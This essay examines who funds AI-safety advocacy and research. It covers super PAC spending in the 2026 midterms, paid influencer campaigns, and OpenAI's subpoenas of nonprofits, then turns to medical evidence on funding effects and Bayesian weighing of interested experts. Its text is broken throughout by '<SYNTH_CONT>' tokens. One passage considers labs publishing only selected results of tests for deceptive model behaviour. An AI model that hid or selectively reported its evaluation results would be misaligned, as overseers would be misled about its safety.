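Andreessen and Horowitz have also funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. The network launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that its main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. These four people supplied about 99% of the money. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about the small circle of donors behind AI safety applies at least as well to this network.

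Some of the network's money is hard to trace. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which pays for advertising about legislation and does not have to name its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

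The Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. That total is more than the budget for fighting regulation, because it includes money from Anthropic, which supports a rival network, Public First, that wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic's larger gifts went to a linked nonprofit on the condition that it not spend them on elections.

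Public First can outspend its opponents. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

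It isn't clear that either network got much for its money. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and ended the midterms with just over $20 million. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Much of the rest of the general election money went to safe seats, where it could win a future member of Congress's goodwill but was unlikely to change the result. These results are also weak evidence against Sacks's theory that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI, since his own side's spending failed to make the public trust it.

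Innovation Council Action has done much less than it promised. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched it in March 2026 with a plan to spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. By June, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no election spending, and a YouTube video from the group had 15 views. A spokesperson replied that earlier reporting on its spending and structure remained accurate. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, still could not find the money in November.

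The group doesn't have to reveal its donors, but Hashim found a company filing in Utah that names its three directors. Two of them are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures. The firm says that it is neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks endorsed the group at its launch, and it repeats his warnings about regulatory capture, so he clearly has a tie to it, but this doesn't establish that he directs it. Coefficient Giving's support for Transformer gives the magazine an interest in this story, but anyone who doubts Hashim can look up the filing.

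### Who was posting in September 2026?

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, many accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI, often by saying that donors or AI companies had paid for the warnings. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was behind the attacks.

Johnston searched X for keywords, with help from AI tools, and collected over 10,000 posts. From these he identified dozens of accounts promoting the message and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time and spiked straight after the resignation.

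The attacks on METR show how far such accusations can stray from the quality of the research. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) says that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. The chief executive's opinions on immigration are not evidence of how well METR tests models.

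Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts had generated and amplified much of the backlash. The network included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

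This is good evidence that people with money or political interests at stake helped spread the attacks, but much weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Johnston selected accounts because they were pushing this message, so we can't use them to estimate how many of AI safety's critics have industry ties. The timing doesn't show much either, because Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September, and almost anyone with strong opinions about AI would have had something to say that week.

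Parker Thayer's case against the people who shared Coxon's thread had the same weakness. So did Sacks's remark that the resignation looked "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors and criticises AI companies, and his analysis appeared in its publication, Model Republic. Unlike most of the accusers, he acknowledges that the accusation fits both sides, conceding that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too.

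A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), found signs of payment by following the shortened links in influencers' posts. Many of the links passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. The address and labels on the final pages pointed to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers by the click or other action. Over 80 influencers had likely taken money to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns, and most of the posts carried no disclosure of payment.

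Common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the United States should let Nvidia sell chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles expressed caution about AI. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. The other clients are harder to identify, and Urban Legend declined to comment. Nvidia didn't necessarily pay for a campaign that helps it, because the Trump administration also supported the chip sales and had allies with money to spend.

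### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a year before Johnston studied his opponents, a man came to his door with a subpoena from OpenAI, which wanted to know who was backing him. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas and describes Johnston as the Midas Project's only employee.

Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit business. OpenAI suspected that competitors were backing some of the nonprofits that also opposed the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, who said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether the funders held shares in competitors. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

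OpenAI had some reason to ask who funded Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's SB 53. Musk had recently offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Encode had supported him in his lawsuit against the company. If a business rival had been paying Encode, the court and the public would have wanted to know. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told critics that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation, as Fortune (2025) reported.

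But OpenAI demanded much more than a list of donors. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes how the company served a second subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally, and how Calvin accused it of intimidation. According to Johnston, OpenAI also demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. A tiny nonprofit has to find a lawyer to respond to such a demand, and some of its contacts may stop talking to it.

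Some of OpenAI's suspicions were also far-fetched. The head of one group, CANI, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, and OpenAI took this as a possible link to Musk, who runs Tesla. The owners were an elderly couple who had given the company the street's old name. Late that August, a federal magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's offer and Meta's possible part in it for the time being, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Musk eventually lost the suit because he had filed it too late, so the outcome didn't depend on who had funded the nonprofits.

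OpenAI's president helped launch Leading the Future in the same month that OpenAI demanded to know who paid its critics. Leading the Future soon had a nonprofit arm with secret donors. Public First's nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors either. Anthropic has disclosed its gifts, but Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) noted that Anthropic was the only known donor. Someone who thinks the public should know who funds Encode should want the same information about both groups.

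### Sceptics with nothing to sell

Many people who reject the warnings own no part of an AI company, and their arguments need an answer regardless of who else benefits from them. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker and an article about IBM telling Congress not to fear an AI "overlord". Of the two, only IBM sells AI, so the same reassurance can come from sources with or without a conflict of interest.

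Pinker argues that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with a desire for power. He says humans evolved to compete for dominance, but a machine built to solve problems need not want to dominate anyone. The usual reply is that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to keep running. Baum suspected that Pinker had put a larger story about human progress ahead of his analysis of AI, but acknowledged that he knew of no documented motive. A critic could just as easily accuse a researcher who has feared AI since university of putting a story about doom ahead of analysis.

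Sebastian Benthall's 2017 paper *Don't Fear the Reaper*, cited in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), challenges the idea that an AI could quickly make itself superintelligent. Benthall models the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with some beliefs about the world and revises them as data comes in. The AI may learn to process data faster or better by rewriting its own code, but it can't create new data that way, so after a certain point it can only improve its predictions by observing more of the world. This limit on self-improvement is real but may not be very comforting, because an AI system with access to the internet and to laboratories could collect a great deal of data. Benthall concluded that policymakers should pay more attention to who controls data.

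Other sceptics think AI will change things gradually. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called AI a step in a longer trend towards more maths and data in daily life. It argued that scientists deserved the credit for discoveries attributed to AI, because they had first recast the problems in a form that AI could handle. That example is less convincing now that AI systems make important discoveries with much less help. Arvind Narayanan, who replied to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard in 2023, has since made a stronger version of the argument with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very useful inventions. They think this leaves time to keep people in control. Their claim is about how people use the models, so faster progress in the models doesn't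 refute it, but it would be hard to defend if companies began handing important decisions to AI within a few years.

Both sides tend to notice independence only in people who agree with them. Alexander treats the conference authors who answered the AI Impacts survey as independent witnesses to the danger. But about half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment below 5%, and that half is just as independent as the rest. Sacks has the same problem with the half who gave estimates of 5% or more, since few of them depend on the donors he blames.

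## Does funding change what research finds?

People who ask who funded a study usually suspect that the money affected its findings. Medical researchers have tested this many times by collecting studies of the same question, sorting them by funder and comparing the results. They often find a funding effect, meaning that studies tend to favour the interests of whoever paid for them.

### Tobacco, medicines and soft drinks

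One of the largest funding effects comes from research on passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those 31 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The articles' quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not predict their conclusions.

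BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that a review was 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful if its authors had tobacco ties. That figure is an odds ratio. The odds of that conclusion were 29 to 2 with a tie and 10 to 65 without one, a ratio of about 94, or 88 after adjusting for the reviews' other features. The probability was about seven times as high with a tie (94% against 13%), which is still a very large difference for people reviewing much the same evidence. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not take it into account.

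The funding effect is smaller in clinical trials than in review articles, which leave more to the author's judgment. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, so if half of the independent studies of a drug found that it worked, we would expect about 64% of the sponsored ones to do so. They were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers covered side effects, too few to tell whether sponsored studies understate them.

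The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, including randomly assigning patients to treatments, keeping track of patients and reporting planned outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. Someone who carefully checked a sponsored trial for the usual flaws would therefore probably miss the bias.

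A company might also get better results for an innocent reason, such as having a better drug. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. Because the drugs were the same, an advantage that varied with the sponsor couldn't come from the drug. Each drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer funded the trial. In an example given by MedPath, the antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded and in one of the three independent trials. With only three independent trials, a gap that wide would turn up by chance about one time in eight, but Oostrom's full set contained 509 trials.

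The effect also appears in nutrition. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) covered 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Two members of the team judged whether each conclusion was favourable or unfavourable to the drink without knowing who had funded the work, and another classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. Among experiments, 37% of those with no industry money reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with none of those funded entirely by industry. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable conclusion were about 7.6 times as high with industry funding, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 46.

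Research on artificial sweeteners is a good test of whether funding affects findings, because some companies gain when sweeteners look bad. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero compared 31 reviews of sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 with no industry sponsor. Every review funded by a competing industry reached an unfavourable conclusion. Reviews were favourable in 18 of 22 cases where authors had a financial conflict of interest, and in one of nine where they had none. (The original article misprinted the last figure as four of nine, which was corrected in 2020.) The numbers are small, but the quality of the product cannot easily explain why the conclusions reversed when the sponsor's interest did.

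To detect a funding effect, researchers have to record who would benefit from each finding, as Lesser and colleagues did. Counting statistically significant results is not enough, because a significant result can be bad for the sponsor. No soft drink company, for example, would want a study to show that soft drinks cause weight gain. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found that, in three nutrition journals, significant main results were more common in studies that reported no funding than in studies funded by industry, but this does not rule out a funding effect.

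### How a sponsor gets a favourable result without fraud

Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. Most of them don't require anyone to falsify data.

The University of Sydney (2019) suggests that industry money may do the most damage to academic freedom at the first stage of research, when the question is chosen. For example, cigarette companies set up a research council that by 1986 had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the council put most of its money into work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive but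 funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

The council also supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work benefited the cigarette companies because they could point to another cause of the disease. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) is named for this technique, in which a company funds and shares research that is accurate and often very good but misleads people about something important.

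After a sponsor chooses a question, the choice of comparison can affect the answer. A drug company can test its product against a placebo or a low dose of a rival drug, when doctors want to know whether it beats the best treatment they already have. People who test AI models face a similar choice. To find out whether a model helps someone plan a biological attack, they can compare people using it with people using nothing, a search engine, or last year's model. These three tests could easily give different answers, even if all were well run. The choice of outcome matters too. It is much quicker to measure whether a drug lowers blood pressure than whether patients live longer, but a drug can lower blood pressure without helping patients live longer.

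The sponsor can also leave unwelcome results unpublished. Oostrom found that this was an important part of the funding effect in psychiatric drugs. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how powerful this method can be. In the model, an established treatment works half the time and a new one works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Scientists test the new treatment and share their results, and policymakers use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs. A propagandist who wants policymakers to prefer the old treatment runs honest tests of the new one but publishes only those in which it did badly.

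Small tests often give misleading results by chance. If each test has ten patients, a treatment that works 55% of the time will fail in more than half of them in about 26% of tests. With 100 patients, that happens in about 13% of tests, and with 1,000 patients, in fewer than one in a thousand. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 patients and wants the treatment to look ineffective should therefore split them among many small trials. At the extreme, the propagandist could run 1,000 trials of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures, so that the treatment appears never to work. No journal would print such trials, but a sponsor who can choose among many small studies has a milder form of the same advantage.

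Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist may not need to run any studies. It can be cheaper and more effective to pass on independent scientists' results that happen to point to the wrong answer. In many of their simulations, this left policymakers almost certain of the wrong answer by the time the scientists were almost certain of the right one. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists directly. A journalist who always reported one study from each side also slowed policymakers in reaching the right answer, even without meaning to mislead anybody. The real danger is probably smaller than these simulations suggest, since the simulated policymakers never suspect the propagandist and real ones often would.

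Finally, the sponsor or the authors can word the conclusion more favorably than the results justify. Lundh and colleagues found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with the studies' own results, although only six papers had checked this. Readers can catch this bias by checking the data tables, but many read only the summary.

### Selection by funding

Some critics of AI's donors allege only that these donors fund researchers whose methods or views already suit them. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) uses the example of a group of heart drugs that killed a great many people to illustrate how such selection can bias a field.

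Cardiologists in the 1970s thought most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so they hoped to prevent them with drugs that made the heartbeat regular. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some patients worse. The Harvard group gave them only to people at high risk and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to find out and cost far less than following patients for years.

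Drug companies preferred to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When the companies organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. When Winkle later noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who stayed enthusiastic kept their funding, published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Eventually even people without company funding judged success by the heartbeat.

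In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' chances of dying. Doctors had been prescribing them widely, and one estimate puts the deaths they caused in the tens of thousands or even the hundreds of thousands. Yet Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth had held the same views before working with the companies, and that several industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger. These people could truthfully say that money had not changed their minds. (Winkle's case is a little less innocent, because anyone who saw him lose his contracts could learn what not to look for.)

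Holman and Bruner built a model whose scientists cannot be corrupted, so that hidden corruption could not explain its results. Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each measures success slightly differently, in a way that makes the drug look better or worse than it is. They share their data and are Bayesian reasoners. A company then pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. From time to time a researcher retires, and the newcomer learns the methods of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. The methods the company favours therefore produce more of the data and are taught to more of the newcomers.

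The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the right answer. But the company's spending had this effect only when researchers used different methods, because otherwise the company had nothing to choose between. AI risk research is vulnerable to this effect because its methods include surveys, philosophical arguments, forecasts and experiments on current models, and researchers disagree about which of these provide evidence about future systems.

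A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 research groups study whether AI systems are dangerous. Fifty use a method that reports high risk in 60% of studies, and the other fifty use a method that reports high risk in 20%. If every group produces the same number of studies, 40% of all the studies report high risk. Now suppose a donor who worries about AI funds the first fifty groups, and their output grows to *k* times that of the others. The share of studies reporting high risk becomes

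(0.6*k* + 0.2) / (*k* + 1).

When *k* is 8, this is 5 divided by 9, or 55.6%. The majority finding has changed from low risk to high risk, though nobody altered a result. If an AI company instead multiplied the output of the other fifty groups by eight, only 24.4% of studies would report high risk.

This doesn't show which method is right. If the first one is better, the donor has moved the literature closer to the truth. But the donor's money doesn't make the method more reliable, so counting studies mostly shows which method the donor prefers.

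With the same numbers, comparing funded and unfunded studies could mislead people who measure funding effects. If each group originally produced one study, the donor has paid for 350 extra studies, of which 60% report high risk, compared with 40% of the 100 that would have existed anyway. Funded studies are then one and a half times as likely to report high risk, a bigger gap than Lundh and colleagues found in medicine, and someone who saw that gap might well conclude that the grants had changed researchers' answers. Comparing only studies that used the first method would show no difference.

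People often suggest adding money from a neutral source, such as a government science agency. In Holman and Bruner's model, this made matters worse when the agency rewarded the most productive researchers. A researcher had to run more than 75 trials per round to qualify. Someone who could run only 60 alone would miss out, but with company money for 20 more would reach 80 and receive a public grant as well. The agency did much better when it ignored company-funded work in choosing whom to support. That rule would be awkward to apply to AI, because a government would have to disregard many of the applicants' best-known papers.

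### What companies fund in social media research

Social media is a closer parallel to AI than heart drugs are, because a few technology companies control the products, the data and much of the money. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or co-written papers with their employees. The search covered the three to five years for which the journals ask authors to declare such ties.

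Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a tie to industry for 49% of the papers. A reader could have spotted a link in only 20% of them, even after checking the acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's own rules seemed to cover. The true numbers may well be higher, because when the team checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, the public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

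They also estimate that about 80% of the papers had an industry tie somewhere among the authors, editors and reviewers. This number is much less certain than the 49%, because journals rarely name reviewers. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who had agreed to be named, about 30% of whom had a recent tie. It also counts slight connections, such as having once co-written a paper with someone at Microsoft, alongside large grants from Meta.

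Some of the findings look like selection by funding. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Papers with industry ties got about twice as much attention as the rest, including in news coverage and policy documents. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news, which directs attention to users, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work, where a company's own design is more likely to be at fault.

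Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not commit to one cause for this pattern. Companies may steer researchers towards certain topics or pick researchers who already like those topics, and successful researchers may attract more offers. They also did not compare the findings of funded and independent papers on the same topic. Their work is good evidence that company ties are common, often undisclosed and unevenly spread across topics, but it doesn't show that any of the papers reached the wrong conclusion.

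### Company money in AI research

In the best-known study of company funding in AI, presented at a conference in 2021, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and could determine the funding of 149. Of these, 52% had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the share was 58%. Also counting past jobs, internships and company-funded training raised it to 97%.

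The 97% is 32 out of 33 people, and it leaves out another 16 whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish. If none of those 16 had a tie, the share would be 65%. The figure also counts a summer internship ten years ago the same as a large grant last year. The 58% is more informative, but in their tables the share for AI professors in general was also 58%. Companies therefore seem to have funded people who wrote about ethics about as often as they funded other AI researchers, which gives little support to the idea that they singled out ethicists to win them over. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim to have proved this intention. They argued that dependence on company money influences research whether or not anyone intends it to, but they did not test this by comparing what funded and unfunded professors concluded.

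Google has used the same argument in its own defence. When a group called Campaign for Accountability published work critical of the company, Google questioned the work by pointing out that its rival Oracle had funded the group.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied a much larger sample of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They counted a paper as industry-funded only if it acknowledged a company's money. The industry-funded share grew from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. These shares are far lower than Abdalla and Abdalla's, mainly because they cover only the funding of a particular paper, while Abdalla and Abdalla counted any industry tie in a professor's career. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022, so companies were far from the field's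 main source of grants.

The industry-funded papers were disproportionately influential. Gnewuch and Ruas classed 12% of them as highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. They also found that industry-funded papers were somewhat more likely to cite one another. In Holman and Bruner's model, a funder's preferred methods spread through this sort of advantage. But companies may also be good at finding strong researchers, and they can supply computing power that universities can't afford. Citation counts measure a paper's influence but can't show whether funding affected its findings.

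### What the labs can keep to themselves

Grants to professors probably influence AI risk research much less than the labs' control over their own staff, models and data does. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry. It also describes corporate safety research as concentrating on alignment and testing, with less attention to problems that appear after release. Companies have good technical reasons for this focus, since they can change a model before release more easily than they can change what customers do. The focus also carries less legal risk, because research on harm to customers could be used against a company in a lawsuit.

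In medicine, a university researcher with a company grant can often insist on the right to publish, but a researcher employed by a frontier lab usually can't. Abdalla and Abdalla cite internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers and required them to consult policy and public relations staff before writing on certain subjects, including the effects of AI. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google's staff from it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

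Those examples are six years old and come from one company, and since then the labs have published many alarming findings about their own models. We still can't tell how the published results compare with the unpublished ones. If a lab runs ten tests for deceptive behaviour and publishes only the three in which its model did worst, the public will think the model is more deceptive than the lab does. If it publishes only the three in which the model did best, the public will worry too little. Every published result could be accurate in both cases, as the failures were in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

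In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several outside researchers who work on AI safety and ethics doubted the rigour and neutrality of research from industry. One complained of a general belief that the labs "have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". But the interviews also showed why the field can't ignore the labs, which have excellent researchers and data on how millions of people use their models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes the same dependence in research on technology generally, where researchers often need the company they want to study to give them access.

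### A study that would compare AI risk findings by funder

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI risk findings by funder. Bak-Coleman has mapped the funding of AI evaluators and says he is doing something similar for academic research, but detecting a funding effect would also require matching that funding to findings. Without that comparison, people who say that donors or labs have bought the field's conclusions, or that AI research must be as compromised as tobacco research was, are relying on analogy with medicine.

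The analogy is weakest for charities. Lesser and colleagues put independent foundations in the "no industry" group, along with universities and most government agencies, because they wanted to measure the effect of company funding. Such studies use charitable funding as the neutral baseline, so they can't show whether a foundation with strong opinions about AI biases the research it funds.

A better study could borrow most of its design from Lesser and colleagues. It would need a fairly narrow question, such as whether current models deceive their users or can help with cyberattacks, so that the papers' answers could be compared. The team would publish its plan in advance, then collect every relevant paper from a set period, including preprints and reports on labs' websites. Two people would read each paper with the names and funding removed, and rate its results and conclusions separately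 as showing high, low or mixed risk. They would sometimes guess who had written a paper, because a lab's report on its own model is hard to disguise.

Someone else, who had not seen the findings, would record the funding. This is easy when papers disclose it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risk, names the Commonwealth Bank of Australia as its funder. The bank reviewed the study's design but had no influence on the analysis. Some of the companies in the sample also fund the MIT group that produced the study. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discloses even more. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they acknowledge that their recommendations could "expand the market for services that Irregular provides". For papers that disclose less, the team would have to search CVs and grant databases, as Bak-Coleman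 and colleagues did.

The team would find it harder to decide which findings each funder would like. A drug company wants a trial to show that its drug works. An AI lab may want its own model to look safe and its rival's to look dangerous, or may be happy for people to think both are frighteningly powerful. A charity that works to reduce AI risk has a reason to welcome signs of danger, but it may also have a reason to dislike bad news about Anthropic if its money is in Anthropic shares. The team would need to write down these expectations before seeing any results.

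There should be enough papers for this comparison. If about half of the independent papers reported high risk, the team would need roughly 200 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in drug trials. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection of AI safety and ethics papers is many times that size, although only some would address a question this narrow.

If a difference appeared, the team would have to find out whether funders had changed researchers' answers or chosen researchers who would have given those answers anyway. It could compare papers that used the same method, or follow Oostrom and look for cases where groups with different funders had tested the same model for the same ability. It could also check whether researchers' findings shifted after they received a grant. The most convincing test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant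 with those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups should be similar in most other ways. Coefficient Giving or another large funder would have to share its records of rejected applications for that test.

Even this study would miss results that labs never released, unless the labs had announced their tests in advance, as companies now often do with drug trials. It also couldn't show whose findings were correct. Cardiologists found that out by counting deaths in a large trial. Researchers can similarly test a claim that a model is no use to hackers by watching what hackers do with it after release, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way in time to learn from the result.

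## How far should a financial interest lower belief in a claim?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from the result, so most people have to decide how far to trust the forecaster. Some philosophers and scientists think the forecaster's finances should make no difference, because who makes a claim doesn't affect whether it is true. Others reply that people who can't judge the evidence have to judge its source, and that financial interests are one of the few things outsiders can see about a source.

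### When the accusation is a fallacy

Logic textbooks use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, and the structure is correct even though daydreams are a poor source of chemistry. A related mistake is the circumstantial ad hominem, which attacks a claim through the speaker's situation, such as their job or shares. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman had this in mind in 1993 when he called medicine's concern with conflicts of interest "the new McCarthyism in science". He wanted readers to judge a paper by its contents.

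Swoboda and colleagues rebuild popular arguments in the debate over AI as numbered premises and say it is of "little or no relevance" who put them forward. This works well for an argument like Benthall's, that an AI can't create new data by rewriting its own code. A reader can follow every step, so the argument would be no weaker if Nvidia had paid for it.

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote a book on ad hominem arguments in 1998, thought textbooks were too strict about them. In one of his examples, someone plays down acid rain and turns out to be on the board of a coal company. Walton thought it reasonable to point this out if it leads listeners to ask for better evidence. He considered it a fallacy to treat the connection as a refutation, or to imply that nothing the director of a coal company says could count.

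In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagined a novice listening to two experts who disagree about something the novice can't assess. The novice can still consider how well each one argues, what other experts think, their credentials, their track records, and their interests and biases. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, so people judging AI risk have to rely more on the other four.

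How far a financial interest should lower belief in a claim depends on the research. Kevin Elliott, a philosopher of science, argued in 2014 that a financial conflict is most worrying when the findings need a lot of interpretation and the people responsible have both a strong incentive and an opportunity to influence them. The medical evidence fits this, since the funding effect was far larger in review articles on passive smoking than in drug trials. A forecast of what future AI systems will do needs about as much interpretation as anything in science, and much more than a test of whether a current model can break into a computer.

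The two camps are mostly talking about different kinds of claims. Motives are irrelevant to an argument that readers can check, but they matter when readers are asked to take someone's word. Much AI risk research contains both checkable arguments and claims that readers are asked to take on trust.

### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much someone's word is worth. Let *p* be the probability you give to the danger before anyone speaks, *a* the chance that a particular expert warns if the danger is real, and *b* the chance that they warn if it isn't. After a warning, your belief should be

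*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A disinterested expert warns with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it isn't. The warning raises your belief to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. The table adds an expert who profits from warning and one who loses by it. All the inputs are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
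|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Profits from warning | 0.95 | 0.6 | 15% | 1.4% |
| Pays a price for warning | 0.5 | 0.02 | 74% | 5.4% |

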